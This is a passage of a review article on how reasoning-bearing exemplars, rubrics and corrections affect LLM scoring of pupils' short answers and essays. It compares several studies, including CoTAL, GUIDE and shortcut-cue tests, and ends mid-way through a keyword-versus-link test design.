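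The evidence is thin, though. A ten-point difference on 40 answers is only four answers, and the differences among the three prompts were only borderline statistically significant for the second rater. The first rater had written the detailed rubric, which may be why the model agreed with that rater more. More than half of the answers scored zero on every criterion, so a harsh model would have matched many of those scores regardless of its reasoning. Chen and Wan report that in later trials on the full class, the scaffold performed inconsistently from run to run. They also report that a newer model, GPT-4o, reliably reached about 75% with the detailed rubric and no scaffold, so a better model may not need one.

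### The same five essays with and without analyses

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) includes the condition missing from Lee and colleagues' study. It compares ordinary scoring prompts with prompts based on evidence-centred design, a method in which test developers first write down what a score should mean, what in a pupil's work would count as evidence for it, and what task would bring out that evidence. The comparison used 1,500 stories by pupils in grades 6 to 8, scored from 0 to 4. In the grade 6 task, pupils retold a babysitter's story from another character's point of view.

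All the prompts included the same rubric. The ordinary prompt with examples used label-only exemplars: five stories, one at each score, with no analysis. The evidence-centred prompt used CoT exemplars, which were the same five scored stories, each with a written analysis that listed the evidence in the story and explained how it justified the score under the rubric. The table gives the QWK between the model's scores and the human scores.

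| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no examples | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Ordinary, label-only exemplars | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary, list of reasoning steps | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Evidence-centred, no examples | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Evidence-centred, CoT exemplars | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |
| Evidence-centred, list of reasoning steps | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.671 |

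CoT exemplars beat label-only exemplars by 0.11 to 0.18. Not all of this gain is due to the analyses, because the evidence-centred prompt also has much longer instructions, with warnings about copying and length, and requires the model to write out its evidence before the score. In the prompts without examples, these changes add 0.05 to 0.09. Subtracting that leaves about 0.06 in grades 6 and 7 and 0.11 in grade 8, which is the best estimate these comparisons offer of what written reasoning adds to a scored example. The estimate assumes that the instructions help equally with and without examples, and they might not. The longer instructions could have helped the model make better use of the five stories, in which case labels would have been enough. Testing an evidence-centred prompt with label-only exemplars would settle this.

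Both prompts had the same five stories, so the framework's criteria for choosing examples can't explain the gain, although Xiong and colleagues attribute it to those criteria.

In grade 6, the model improved most at recognising stories that deserved a 0 or a 4, and it got slightly worse at recognising a 1. The sample had 100 stories at each score. With label-only exemplars, the model gave a 4 to 2 of the 100 stories that deserved one. The evidence-centred prompt raised this to 10 without examples and to 40 with CoT exemplars. For stories that deserved a 0, the corresponding numbers were 33, 34 and 62. Both prompts with exemplars used a pupil's copy of the source text as the example of a 0, and the CoT exemplar added an analysis explaining that copied work gets a 0. The evidence-centred instructions already had a rule about copying, yet neither the labelled example nor the rule made much difference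 alone.

The list of reasoning steps instead lowered QWK in all three grades with both kinds of prompt. It told the model to consider the story's clarity, development, organisation and language before scoring. With the ordinary version, the model gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, when only 20% deserved it. One possible reason is that the steps are generic. They tell the model to weigh strengths and weaknesses, which most stories have, but omit the rubric's distinction between a summary and a narrative.

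Xiong and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning separately before it answers. Because it reasons under every prompt, "without reasoning" does not mean what it meant for GPT-4 in 2023, and a CoT exemplar can only change what the model reasons about. This makes the result more relevant to current models, nearly all of which can work this way. It also makes it harder to attribute the gain to extra reasoning steps, although experiments that corrupt the reasoning in exemplars test that more directly. The prompts contained either no examples or five, so the study does not show whether two analysed stories would work as well or ten would work better.

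### What a rubric does on its own

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that the effect of a rubric is far from steady, so we can't subtract it from Lee and colleagues' results to recover the effect of reasoning. They ran five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays from three public datasets. One prompt gave only the scale and, where there were several, the names of the traits to score. The other added the full rubric. Neither prompt included exemplars or asked for reasoning, so they differed only in the rubric.

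On the dataset with a single overall score, the rubric improved QWK for all five models, in the best case from 0.533 to 0.601. On the two datasets with separate scores for traits such as grammar and organisation, it lowered QWK in seven of the ten comparisons, raised it in two and left one unchanged. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long trait descriptions interfere with each other when a prompt includes several of them. The rubric's effect varies too much to estimate the result for Lee and colleagues' missing prompt by assuming a fixed gain.

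Their figures also show how QWK can rise without the model judging any better. Llama 3.1 70B, their best model, scored essays 0.39 points too low on average without the rubric and only 0.05 points too low with it. With the rubric, it also used more of the scale. Putting their published averages into the covariance formula for QWK gives a correlation between model and human scores of about 0.62 without the rubric and 0.60 with it. The rubric made the model less severe but apparently did not help it tell better essays from worse ones.

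Harsh scoring alone can account for much of a model's disagreement with human raters. On grammar, in the dataset of essays by English learners, the same model scored about a point too low and had a QWK of 0.20 when the prompt gave only the trait names. By the same formula, adding a point to every score would raise QWK to about 0.49 without changing what the model attends to. Kucia and colleagues needed only five scored essays to detect this bias. A school with a few scored essays could use them to correct the model's severity instead of putting them in the prompt. Exemplars should improve agreement more than this correction does before anyone concludes that they convey a rater's reasoning.

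Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six configurations of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude grade 28 students' discrete mathematics exams, varying only whether the instructions were strict or generous about partial credit. Generous instructions brought every model's marks closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the model became worse at ranking the students, and the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

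Xiong and colleagues' result holds up under this check. In grade 6, the model's average score was 1.89 with label-only exemplars and 1.95 with CoT exemplars, against a human average of 2.00, so a change in severity explains little of the gain. The rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.76 to 0.83, and it rose by more in the other two grades. The CoT exemplars, or the instructions that came with them, helped the model rank the stories more like the raters did.

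### Examples for LLM judges

Examples for LLM judges usually include grades but no reasoning. In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) had lecturers in Karlsruhe grade language models' answers to university computer science exams, then tested three models as judges of the same answers. They varied the number of graded examples from zero to two and, separately, whether the judge saw a reference answer. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the grade, but none of the examples contained any, so the experiment can't show what reasoning in the examples would add.

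It does show that examples and criteria can partly replace each other. On questions without images, the grades from GPT-4V, the strongest judge, correlated at 0.61 with the lecturers' grades when it had neither examples nor a reference answer. Two examples from the same question raised this to 0.67, the reference answer alone raised it to 0.70, and both together raised it to 0.72. A single example from the same question, without the reference answer, did not help. GPT-4V and a weaker model, Mixtral, repeated the example's grade about a quarter of the time. A written reason might discourage this by tying the grade to something in the example that the new answer lacks, but it would also give the model more text to copy.

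Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, compared graded examples with rubrics in prompts for GPT-4.1, which scored free-text answers to detective puzzles from 0 to 3. The answers came from both people and language models. With two or three graded examples at each score level, GPT-4.1 matched human markers exactly on 86.5% of test answers. When a rubric it had written from the examples replaced them, it matched on 86.8%, or 87.4% if it wrote the rubric without seeing the puzzle's solution. The comparison did not vary the amount of reasoning, and it did not fully separate examples from rubrics because the generated rubrics included sample answers. The human markers matched each other on 88.6% of the answers, which left almost no room for any better prompt to show an advantage.

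## Examples written from raters' disagreements and the model's mistakes

A prompt has room for only a few scored answers, so the choice matters. Xiong and colleagues used one story at each score. A group at Vanderbilt University instead picks answers that the raters or the model found hard to score, and writes reasoning that shows how to score them. Lumley's raters gave the same off-topic texts different scores because they read the rubric differently. An exemplar built on one of those texts could show a model which reading to follow, which easy examples would not have done.

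### From a disagreement to an exemplar

Cohn and colleagues introduced the procedure in their 2024 classroom study. Pupils in a middle-school Earth science unit examined a fictional student's diagram of what happens to rain when it reaches the ground. Arrows stood for rainfall, the water absorbed by the ground, and runoff, the water that flows away over the surface. The diagram had two mistakes. The runoff arrow pointed uphill, and the absorption arrow was larger than the rainfall arrow, which would mean the ground absorbed more water than fell. Question 1 asked what the sizes of the arrows meant, question 2 asked for two things the diagram did well, and question 3 asked for two things to change. Together the questions had nine one-point subscores, five for stating a science concept and four for explaining it with a scientific principle.

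Two of the researchers independently scored a random fifth of the answers. They discussed each disagreement until they settled on a score, and did further rounds until Cohen's kappa exceeded 0.7 on every subscore. Cohen's kappa is the unweighted version of QWK, and the two are identical for a single point that a pupil either earns or misses. Question 3 took one round, question 1 two, and question 2 three. One of the researchers then scored all the answers.

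The ordinary exemplars came from answers that both raters had scored alike. Others came from disagreements that had affected several answers, which the group later called sticking points. In one later task, for example, pupils could earn 2 points by showing that they understood the constraints on a design, such as its cost. The raters agreed to give the points even to a pupil who showed a general understanding but named no constraint. An exemplar for such an answer follows the usual template of evidence, criterion and score, so the raters' decision appears as an application of the rubric. For each point, every prompt also had at least one exemplar that earned it and one that missed it.

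The researchers then ran the prompt on validation answers, scored answers that were in neither the prompt nor the final test. They had about 43 of these per exemplar. A researcher read the model's reasoning wherever its score was wrong and looked for the mistake that caused the most wrong scores. They then added to the prompt an answer on which the model had made this mistake, along with corrected reasoning. On question 3, GPT-4 wrongly gave the point for the runoff arrow 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld it. In more than half of the cases where it wrongly gave the point, the pupil had said that the arrows needed to change direction, although only the runoff arrow did. The researchers added one of these answers to the prompt and explained why it didn't earn the point.

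The group calls this step active learning. In machine learning, the term usually means that a program chooses the cases it most needs a person to label. Here every answer already had a label, and a person chose the cases.

Two people who disagree have to say what the score depends on, which gives exemplars like these one advantage over a rationale that a rater writes alone after scoring. The exemplars still reflect a negotiated consensus, in this case between two researchers on the project.

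### Results on nine subscores

Cohn and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which included the rubric. The table gives the QWK for each subscore. The numbers in brackets show how many scores were wrong, assuming a test set of 53 answers per question, which fits the published accuracies.

| Subscore | Zero-shot | Label-only exemplars | CoT exemplars | CoT exemplars and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
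| Q1 arrow size | 0.68 (7) | 1.00 (0) | 0.89 (2) | 0.95 (1) |
| Q2 arrow direction | 0.78 (5) | 0.60 (7) | 0.95 (1) | 0.95 (1) |
| Q2 arrow direction, explanation | 0.47 (4) | 0.36 (6) | 0.41 (5) | 0.30 (4) |
| Q2 arrow size | 0.39 (12) | 0.39 (12) | 0.77 (5) | 0.83 (3) |
| Q2 arrow size, explanation | 0.65 (2) | 0.79 (1) | 0.55 (3) | 0.65 (2) |
| Q3 runoff direction | 0.77 (6) | 0.80 (5) | 0.84 (4) | 0.75 (6) |
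| Q3 runoff direction, explanation | 0.79 (3) | 0.82 (3) | 0.83 (3) | 0.94 (1) |
| Q3 arrow size | 0.67 (7) | 0.73 (6) | 0.65 (8) | 0.83 (4) |
| Q3 arrow size, explanation | 0.79 (1) | 1.00 (0) | 0.64 (3) | 1.00 (0) |
| All wrong scores | 47 | 40 | 34 | 22 |

Adding reasoning to the label-only exemplars raised QWK on five subscores and lowered it on four. Overall, wrong scores fell from 40 to 34 out of 477. They fell from 19 to 6 on the two subscores for question 2's concept points, but rose from 21 to 28 on the other seven subscores.

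Question 2 was also the one on which the raters needed three rounds to agree. Many pupils answered it vaguely or put a correct and an incorrect statement in the same answer. If an exemplar's reasoning mainly conveys a local convention, it should help most where the raters had to invent one, and this result fits that idea. But one question is weak evidence, and reasoning did not help with the explanation points on the same question.

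Several of the larger changes in QWK come from very few answers. The published figures imply that only three of the 53 pupils deserved the point for the last subscore. QWK fell from 1.00 to 0.64 there because GPT-4 with CoT exemplars gave the point to those three and to three others. Only two pupils deserved the explanation point for arrow direction on question 2. The zero-shot prompt and the corrected prompt each produced four wrong scores for that point, but QWK was 0.47 for the zero-shot prompt and 0.30 for the corrected prompt, because the corrected prompt missed one of the two deserving pupils. The rise from 0.39 to 0.77 on question 2 reflects a net gain of seven correctly scored answers and is harder to attribute to chance.

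The corrections seem to have helped more than the initial reasoning did, cutting wrong scores from 34 to 22. But the corrected prompts also had more exemplars, with 12 instead of 4 on question 1, 10 instead of 5 on question 2 and 9 instead of 5 on question 3. Cohn and colleagues did not try a prompt with the same number of ordinary exemplars, so the gain could come from the corrections or from having more exemplars. They also did not try adding the difficult answers with scores but no reasoning. Question 1 had no room for improvement, because four label-only exemplars already produced no errors.

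Research on mathematics gives some reason to suspect that a difficult example can work without an explanation. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models prompts with eight maths problems, each followed by a wrong answer and a right one. Some prompts also included GPT-4's explanation of each mistake. On average, the models did better without these explanations.

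One of their tasks resembles scoring, since the model had to label a new answer as right or wrong. On GSM8K, Cohere's Command R scored 57.0 out of 100 on a measure of labelling accuracy with the explanations and 64.2 without them. On another set of problems, the explanations raised its score from 60.3 to 64.1. A model can find the mistake in a wrong sum by comparing it with a right one. It would have more trouble inferring from one score that a pupil need not name a constraint, so explanations may help more in scoring exemplars than in maths ones.

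### Keywords, reused evidence and corrections that went too far

The lead author, who had taken no part in the scoring, reviewed the 22 disagreements that remained after the corrections and sided with GPT-4 in three. In the rest, the group found that GPT-4's scores sometimes depended on particular words. The model rewarded the word "because", and it counted "arrow size" as evidence that the pupil had used the idea correctly, even when the answer didn't connect the arrow to the movement of water. It also treated "run off" and "runoff" as different words.

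Cohn and colleagues associate these errors with exemplar reasoning that had become too detailed. They did not test this, but it is plausible. An exemplar might quote "because the ground can't absorb more than the rain" as evidence for a point. A reader who knows the science can tell that the point is for comparing the two amounts, but going by the template alone, it could also be for the word "because".

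On question 3, GPT-4 tended to award two points for the same evidence. A pupil who had only identified the wrong arrow could get both the concept point and the explanation point for the same words. The initial exemplars did not address this. After the researchers added reasoning that did, the problem largely went away, and the three undeserved explanation points for arrow size disappeared from the test results. This is the procedure's clearest success. The mistake was common, and the rule against it was simple and applied in the same way to every answer.

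Question 2 asked what the diagram did well, and some pupils answered "the amount of absorption". They had arguably understood that the size of an arrow stands for a quantity of water, but both raters withheld the point because the absorption arrow was one of the diagram's two mistakes. GPT-4 gave the point. When the researchers added an exemplar to correct this, GPT-4 began to get other answers wrong that it had scored correctly before.

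Cohn and colleagues call this overfitting, a word that normally describes a model whose weights fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Here the weights don't change, and the problem arises because one example is compatible with several rules. In the exercise about the iced glass, suppose the raters give no credit for "It condensed" because the pupil names the process without saying what condensed. A model given an exemplar that scores this answer 0 might apply any of three rules: "condensed" needs a subject, short answers score 0, or "condensed" earns nothing. If it applies the last rule, it will also mark down "The vapour in the air cooled and condensed".

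The correction for the runoff arrow showed no benefit either. On that subscore, wrong scores in the test rose from four to six after the researchers added their corrections to the question 3 prompt. A difference of two answers may be chance, but it is a reason to check a correction against answers the model already scored correctly, as well as against the mistake it was written to fix.

The number of examples may matter by itself. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) reports that some models got worse at classifying software requirements when the prompt contained too many examples, even relevant ones. The best number varied by model, and the task has little in common with marking science answers.

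For question 2, the researchers eventually decided that both the question and the rubric needed rewriting. Some other projects revise the rubric from the start. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, used a model to generate questions for an expert about points in the rubric that it identified as unclear. They used the answers to add rules to the rubric instead of examples to the prompt.

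### Pairs of similar answers with different scores

A second example can narrow down what an ambiguous correction means. A prompt could show the answer about absorption, which earned no point, beside an answer about the rainfall arrow, which earned one. The two answers would differ mainly in which arrow they mentioned, so that would be the obvious reason for their different scores.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, built a program called GUIDE that looks for such pairs. It starts with a pool of scored answers and has a language model write a rationale for each one that lacks an expert's. It then tests small sets of these exemplars on validation answers. To improve the best set so far, it adds or swaps in an exemplar whose text is similar to one already in the set but whose score is one point higher or lower. If two sets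 are equally accurate, it prefers the one with more of these pairs. The language model then rewrites each rationale to explain why the answer did not get the score just above or just below. The cycle repeats several times.

For the iced glass, GUIDE might pair "The water in the air cooled on the glass and made drops", which scores 2, with "The water in the air landed on the glass and made drops", which scores 1. The answers differ by only one word, and the rationales would have to explain why that word changes the score.

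Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE on answers in physics and chemistry and on teachers' answers about how to teach. They report that it clearly outperformed the usual method of choosing examples similar to the new answer, with especially robust gains on borderline cases.

GUIDE saves a great deal of work, but a model, not a rater, writes most of the reasoning in its exemplars. The model is given the correct score before it writes the rationale, so it can always produce a justification. If asked why Lumley's short text scored 3 and not 4, it might well cite the spelling, as the rater did. GUIDE would keep that rationale if it raised accuracy on the validation answers, because the program checks only the scores against human scores, not the reasons.

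### One correction and a list of guidelines

In *CoTAL*, Cohn and colleagues changed their own procedure to reduce overfitting. Instead of several correcting examples per prompt, they added one, aimed at the most persistent error. They also wrote some of the raters' agreed conventions as guidelines that the reasoning in the exemplars could cite alongside the rubric. For example, they instructed GPT-4 to ignore the order in which pupils listed their rules. Unlike an example, a guideline states how far a convention extends, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

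They tried the revised procedure on three more tasks from the same curriculum, with answers from about 160 sixth-grade pupils on each:

- In the Rules Task, pupils wrote three conditional statements saying how much water the ground absorbs and how much runs off when the rainfall is below, equal to or above the most the ground can absorb. The rubric had nine points.
- In the Debugging Task, they looked for five errors in a fictional classmate's program based on those rules, for one point each.
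- In the Engineering Task, they said whether they could compare two schoolyard designs that the fictional student had tested with different amounts of rain. They received a single score from 0 to 4.

The baseline was a zero-shot prompt for scores only. In the table, "wrong scores" means errors on separate points in the first two tasks and errors in the single score in the third.

| Task | Wrong scores, baseline | Wrong scores, CoTAL | QWK on total, baseline | QWK on total, CoTAL |
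|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13 of 288 | 8 of 288 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Debugging | 21 of 165 | 16 of 165 | 0.561 | 0.779 |
| Engineering | 4 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 0.970 | 0.965 |

The share of correct scores across all three tasks rose modestly, from about 92% to about 95%. The largest percentage improvement Cohn and colleagues report, 38.9%, is the relative rise in QWK on the Debugging Task. The baseline gave ten of the 33 pupils too high a total on that task, six of them by two points or more. CoTAL reduced the number of these larger overestimates from six to two, which is why QWK rose so much. Agreement remained poor on one of the five errors, a command in the wrong place, where QWK rose from 0.178 to 0.404.

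The Debugging Task, which had the biggest gain, is the only one of the three in which the researchers did not add a correcting example, so active learning did not contribute to that gain. The prompt had to describe the faulty program in words, which left too little space for another example in GPT-4's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once.

On the Rules Task, part of the improvement was in arithmetic. The baseline gave 17 of 32 pupils the wrong total, and seven of those totals were one point too low because GPT-4 added its subscores incorrectly. With CoTAL, ten totals were wrong, two of them for this reason. So perhaps five of the seven corrected totals had nothing to do with how the model judged the answers, and adding the subscores in a spreadsheet could have corrected them.

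On the Engineering Task, by contrast, the number of errors fell but QWK also dropped slightly. One of the two remaining errors was off by more than a point, which QWK penalises heavily. The baseline QWK was already 0.970, close to the 0.975 between the two raters. Cohn and colleagues attribute the reduction in errors to the correcting example. Before they added it, GPT-4 had not connected words such as "cost" with the rubric's criterion on design constraints.

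None of these figures isolates the effect of the exemplars. Unlike the baseline, the CoTAL prompts included exemplars with reasoning, asked for reasoning about the new answer and, for two tasks, included a correction. Cohn and colleagues refer readers to their 2024 study for the effect of each part, but that study covered different questions. The reasoning in its exemplars helped on about half of the subscores.

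### Correct evidence and the wrong score

Cohn and colleagues say that making GPT-4 quote the answer and cite the rubric keeps its output faithful to the criteria, but some of the errors they publish count against this. On the Rules Task, one pupil wrote, "If rainfall is equal to Absorption limit, set absorption to absorption limit." The rubric accepted either the rainfall or the absorption limit as the value, so the pupil had met the criterion. GPT-4 quoted the right passage and stated the right criterion, but called the answer incorrect on the grounds that the pupil should have used one of those two values.

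On the Engineering Task, a pupil said that no comparison was possible because one design was better on cost and the other on absorption. The raters gave this 2 points. GPT-4 identified that the pupil understood the trade-offs between the constraints, but did not award the 2 points because the pupil had not mentioned any constraint "by name", which the prompt did not require. The raters had settled this question when they discussed their sticking points, and the correcting exemplar showed that an answer about trade-offs earns 2 points.

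Another pupil wrote, "Morgan needs to check how other amounts of rainfall affect her design." GPT-4 gave this 3 points, which a pupil could earn only by noticing that the two tests had used different amounts of rain. The raters had discussed this distinction at length, and both the rubric and the guidelines emphasised it.

In one Debugging Task case, a pupil proposed a change to "the third rule", which covers heavy rain. GPT-4 identified the rule correctly but matched it to a line of code from a different rule, and gave a point for finding the error in that line. Its explanation looks thorough, with a quotation, a line number and a rubric criterion, and a teacher would have to check the code to see that it is wrong.

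These cases are a small part of the output, and GPT-4 applied the rubric sensibly in most of its explanations. But they show that an exemplar can teach the form of a rater's reasoning without ensuring that the score follows from it. They also limit how much a teacher can rely on a quick check that the quotation appears in the pupil's answer, since this confirms the evidence but not the step from the evidence to the score.

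### The same curriculum with a newer model

In *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2026), the group later published the step-by-step comparison that *CoTAL* lacks. They used GPT-4o to score 104 new pupils' answers to revised versions of the same three tasks. The prompts with exemplars had only two, one answer with full marks and one with none. The table gives QWK and, in brackets, how many of the 50 test answers per task received the right score.

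| Task | Zero-shot | Label-only exemplars | CoT exemplars | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.91 (31) | 0.94 (34) | 0.96 (36) | not needed |
| Debugging | 0.92 (36) | 0.94 (37) | 0.96 (39) | not needed |
| Engineering | 0.90 (41) | 0.81 (39) | 0.85 (39) | 0.91 (43) |

Exemplars with reasoning produced higher QWK than label-only exemplars on all three tasks, which is more consistent than the 2024 results. The gains were small, with two more correct scores on each of the first two tasks and no more on the third. On the Engineering Task, both prompts with two exemplars did worse than the prompt with none. The 95% confidence intervals for that task extend 0.10 to 0.16 on either side, so this drop could easily be chance.

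The corrections, a clearer rubric and one extra exemplar, restored the lost agreement on the Engineering Task and left the model with two more correct scores than it had without any exemplars. The comparison does not separate their effects. For the Rules and Debugging Tasks, the researchers read GPT-4o's scores on 20 validation answers, found errors but no pattern in them, and changed nothing. They left isolated errors alone as a rule, because a correction for one odd answer is likely to disrupt the scoring of others.

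On the Debugging Task, GPT-4 had reached a QWK of 0.561 zero-shot, without exemplars, and 0.779 with the full CoTAL prompt. GPT-4o later reached 0.92 zero-shot. The group had revised the questions and rubrics in the meantime, and the pupils were different, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Even so, a better model and clearer materials together raised the score more than the exemplars had, and left less room for exemplars to improve it.

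### What the claim of generality covers

Cohn and colleagues describe CoTAL as generalisable, meaning it can score answers to different types of question, in different subjects and under differently structured rubrics. The evidence supports this in a limited sense, in that the same steps produced a usable prompt for one task each in science, programming and engineering, and for rubrics with separate points as well as one with a single scale.

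Only the procedure carried over. For each task, two people again scored a sample and resolved their disagreements, then wrote a new prompt with new exemplars. Cohn and colleagues say that each task needed its own prompt. They never used the exemplars for one task to score another, so the results don't show whether a model can apply a rater's reasoning to a new question. All three tasks also concern water runoff in one curriculum, the pupils attended one school, and the same research group wrote the prompts. The group mentions later uses of the approach in nursing and in the analysis of classroom discussion, which would be better evidence that it works across subjects and settings.

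Cohn and colleagues also suggest that a few exemplars could adapt a model to an individual teacher's preferences. But their exemplars recorded researchers' decisions, and the two teachers they interviewed only reviewed the results. One teacher admitted to sometimes giving pupils credit for what they must have meant, and said this was easier to avoid with unfamiliar pupils. Exemplars drawn from that teacher's marking might pass on the habit. The model would have no information about the pupils, so it could only learn to score vague answers generously.

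The main practical limit is the labour involved. Several rounds of scoring and discussion for each question may be worthwhile for a test that thousands of pupils take, but a teacher with 25 answers to mark could finish sooner by hand. Newer models still require some of this work. In the later study with GPT-4o, pupils received feedback within hours instead of weeks, but only after the researchers had again scored samples, resolved their disagreements and revised the prompts.

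## Tests of whether examples teach the criteria or surface cues

A model that learns from the wrong feature of an exemplar can still score most ordinary answers correctly, so researchers need to check more than its accuracy on those answers. They can ask the model to write down its criteria and compare them with the raters'. They can also change an answer's wording while keeping its substance fixed, or the reverse, and see whether the score changes. Stated criteria are easy to read, but the model may not use them when it scores. Altering answers tests the scoring itself, but only for the cues researchers thought to alter.

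### Rubrics written from graded answers

In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, to write out its criteria for scoring 12 middle-school science questions, mostly on physics. Experts had written an analytic rubric for each question. One rule, for example, was that water and dye particles move faster when the water is hot. In the basic condition, Mixtral was given the expert rubrics for 11 questions and wrote one for the twelfth. Other conditions gave it only one sample rubric, added the question's holistic rubric, or added as many as five graded pupil answers.

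A smaller language model then compared each of Mixtral's rules with each expert rule and rated how similar they were in meaning, from 0 to 1. Precision, P, is the share of Mixtral's rules that reached 0.5 with at least one expert rule. Recall, R, is the share of expert rules that reached 0.6 with at least one of Mixtral's. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

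Mixtral also used each rubric to score 100 answers per question. The table gives averages over the 12 questions.

| Rubric | Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.8% |
| Written by experts | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, from 1 sample rubric | 3.25 | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, from 11 sample rubrics | 2.50 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 49.4% |
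| The same, with holistic rubric | 2.75 | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 54.6% |
| The same 11, with graded answers | 3.33 | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 | 48.4% |

Graded answers lowered F1 from 0.664 to 0.350, a statistically significant drop. Precision fell much further than recall. With the graded answers, Mixtral wrote more rules than before, and on average two-thirds of them matched nothing in the expert rubric.

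Wu and colleagues read the incorrect rules for nine of the questions. Most of those that Mixtral wrote after seeing graded answers named a topic but made no scientific claim about it. One question asks pupils to explain how their model of heated water shows a change in the molecules' movement and in the temperature. One of Mixtral's rules for it was "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", and another required the molecules' kinetic energy before and after heating. A pupil who thinks that molecules slow down when heated could satisfy both. These rules, which Wu and colleagues call shortcuts, would often lead to the right score because pupils who mention kinetic energy usually understand the science.

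The experts' rules are sometimes similar to those in Mixtral's keyword rubrics. For the question about dye, one expert rule requires only that the key to the pupil's drawing identify the water and dye particles. But the same rubric also has a rule about how the particles move at each temperature, and Mixtral's rubrics lacked rules of that kind.

Some of the mismatch is only in the wording. When given one sample rubric, Mixtral wrote that the air molecules in a ball move more slowly in the cold. The expert rule was that they move faster in the heat, so the comparison counted Mixtral's version as an error. The team's own reading suggests that wording explains much of the mismatch in that condition, but little of it when Mixtral was given graded answers.

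The poorer rubric lowered accuracy only from 49.4% to 48.4%, or 12 answers out of 1,200. Perhaps the keywords and the understanding occurred together in most answers, or Mixtral did not follow either rubric closely. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and accuracy, and conclude that rubrics closer to the experts' improve scoring. Calculating the correlation from the table's six rows gives the same figure, but two rows have an F1 fixed in advance, at 0 for no rubric and 1 for the experts' own. Three of the other four differ in accuracy by a percentage point or less. One of Mixtral's rubrics gave the highest accuracy, above the experts' own.

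The graded answers in this study included scores but no reasoning, so the result supports a worry about exemplars that give only scores. According to an article from the University of Georgia, where most of the team worked, models rely on shortcuts especially when graded examples come without explanations. That may be right, but the study didn't test examples with explanations, so whether they would help remains open.

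The study by Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how well label-only exemplars work. They say they left scored examples out of the scoring prompts, so the 48.4% is the accuracy of scoring with a rubric that Mixtral had written from graded answers. A model might summarise five graded answers badly and still use them sensibly when it scores a sixth. Mixtral is also an old model, and without a rubric it did little better than guessing among three levels.

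### Cues planted in the examples

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the examples and test whether the model relies on it. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) had a model label reviews as positive or negative. They put four labelled reviews in the prompt and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of those with one label. They then added the same sentence to reviews in the test set that deserved the other label.

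On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, fell from 96% to 62% when a planted sentence appeared in both the examples and the test reviews. When the sentence appeared only in the examples, accuracy fell by less than 4 points, so its presence there does not by itself explain the larger drop. Planting it in one of eight examples still caused a large drop. Shakespearean English also worked as a cue. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, which holds in many but not all of their comparisons. On product reviews, for example, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 35 points for OPT-13B and by 49 points or more for the smaller OPT models.

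Pupils' answers naturally contain cues like these. If the exemplar that scored 2 is long and tidy and the one that scored 0 is short and misspelt, a model cannot tell from the scores alone whether length, spelling or science made the difference. Written reasoning could explain the scores, but the examples in this experiment had none, and the models were tiny by current standards. *S-GRADES* (2026) suggests a similar weakness in a newer model, Llama 4 Scout, whose agreement with raters collapsed on one test when its exemplars came from a different dataset.

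### Two answers about the glass

For the invented question about the iced glass, a pair of answers can test whether keywords or the explanation determine the score:

- Answer A: "It is about water vapour, cooling and condensation on the glass."
- Answer B: "There is water in the air that you can't see. The cold glass chills it and it turns into drops."

Answer A uses all the terms but states no causal link. It does not say where the vapour was or what happened to it, so a rater gives it 0. Answer B states the link in plain words and earns 2. A scoring framework in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* likewise has one dimension for whether the relevant concepts appear and another for whether the relations between them are correct.

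| Model's score for A | Model's score for B | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | The model agrees with the rater and did not need the keywords |
| 2 | 0 | The keywords determine the score |
| 2 | 2 | The model follows plain wording but also accepts a list of terms as an explanation |
| 0 | 0 | Terms alone are not enough, but the model may require them as well as the link, or may dislike informal wording |
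| 1 | 1 | The model gives some credit for terms and some for the link, or puts any doubtful answer in the middle |

If both answers get a 2, the model has probably filled in the link missing from answer A. Xiaoming Zhai, one of Wu's co-authors, calls this "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia article. For example, when a pupil mentions a rise in temperature, the model scores the answer as if the pupil knows that the particles move faster.

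Even a 0 and a 2 don't settle the matter, because answer B is also nearly twice as long. Two more answers help. Answer C, "Water vapour in the air cools on the glass and condenses", has both the terms and the link and earns 2. Answer D, "The glass got wet on the outside", has neither and earns 0. Writing each letter for the score of that answer,

$$\text{keyword effect} = \frac{A+C}{2} - \frac{B+D}{2}, \qquad \text{link effect} = \frac{B+C}{2} - \frac{A+D}{2}$$

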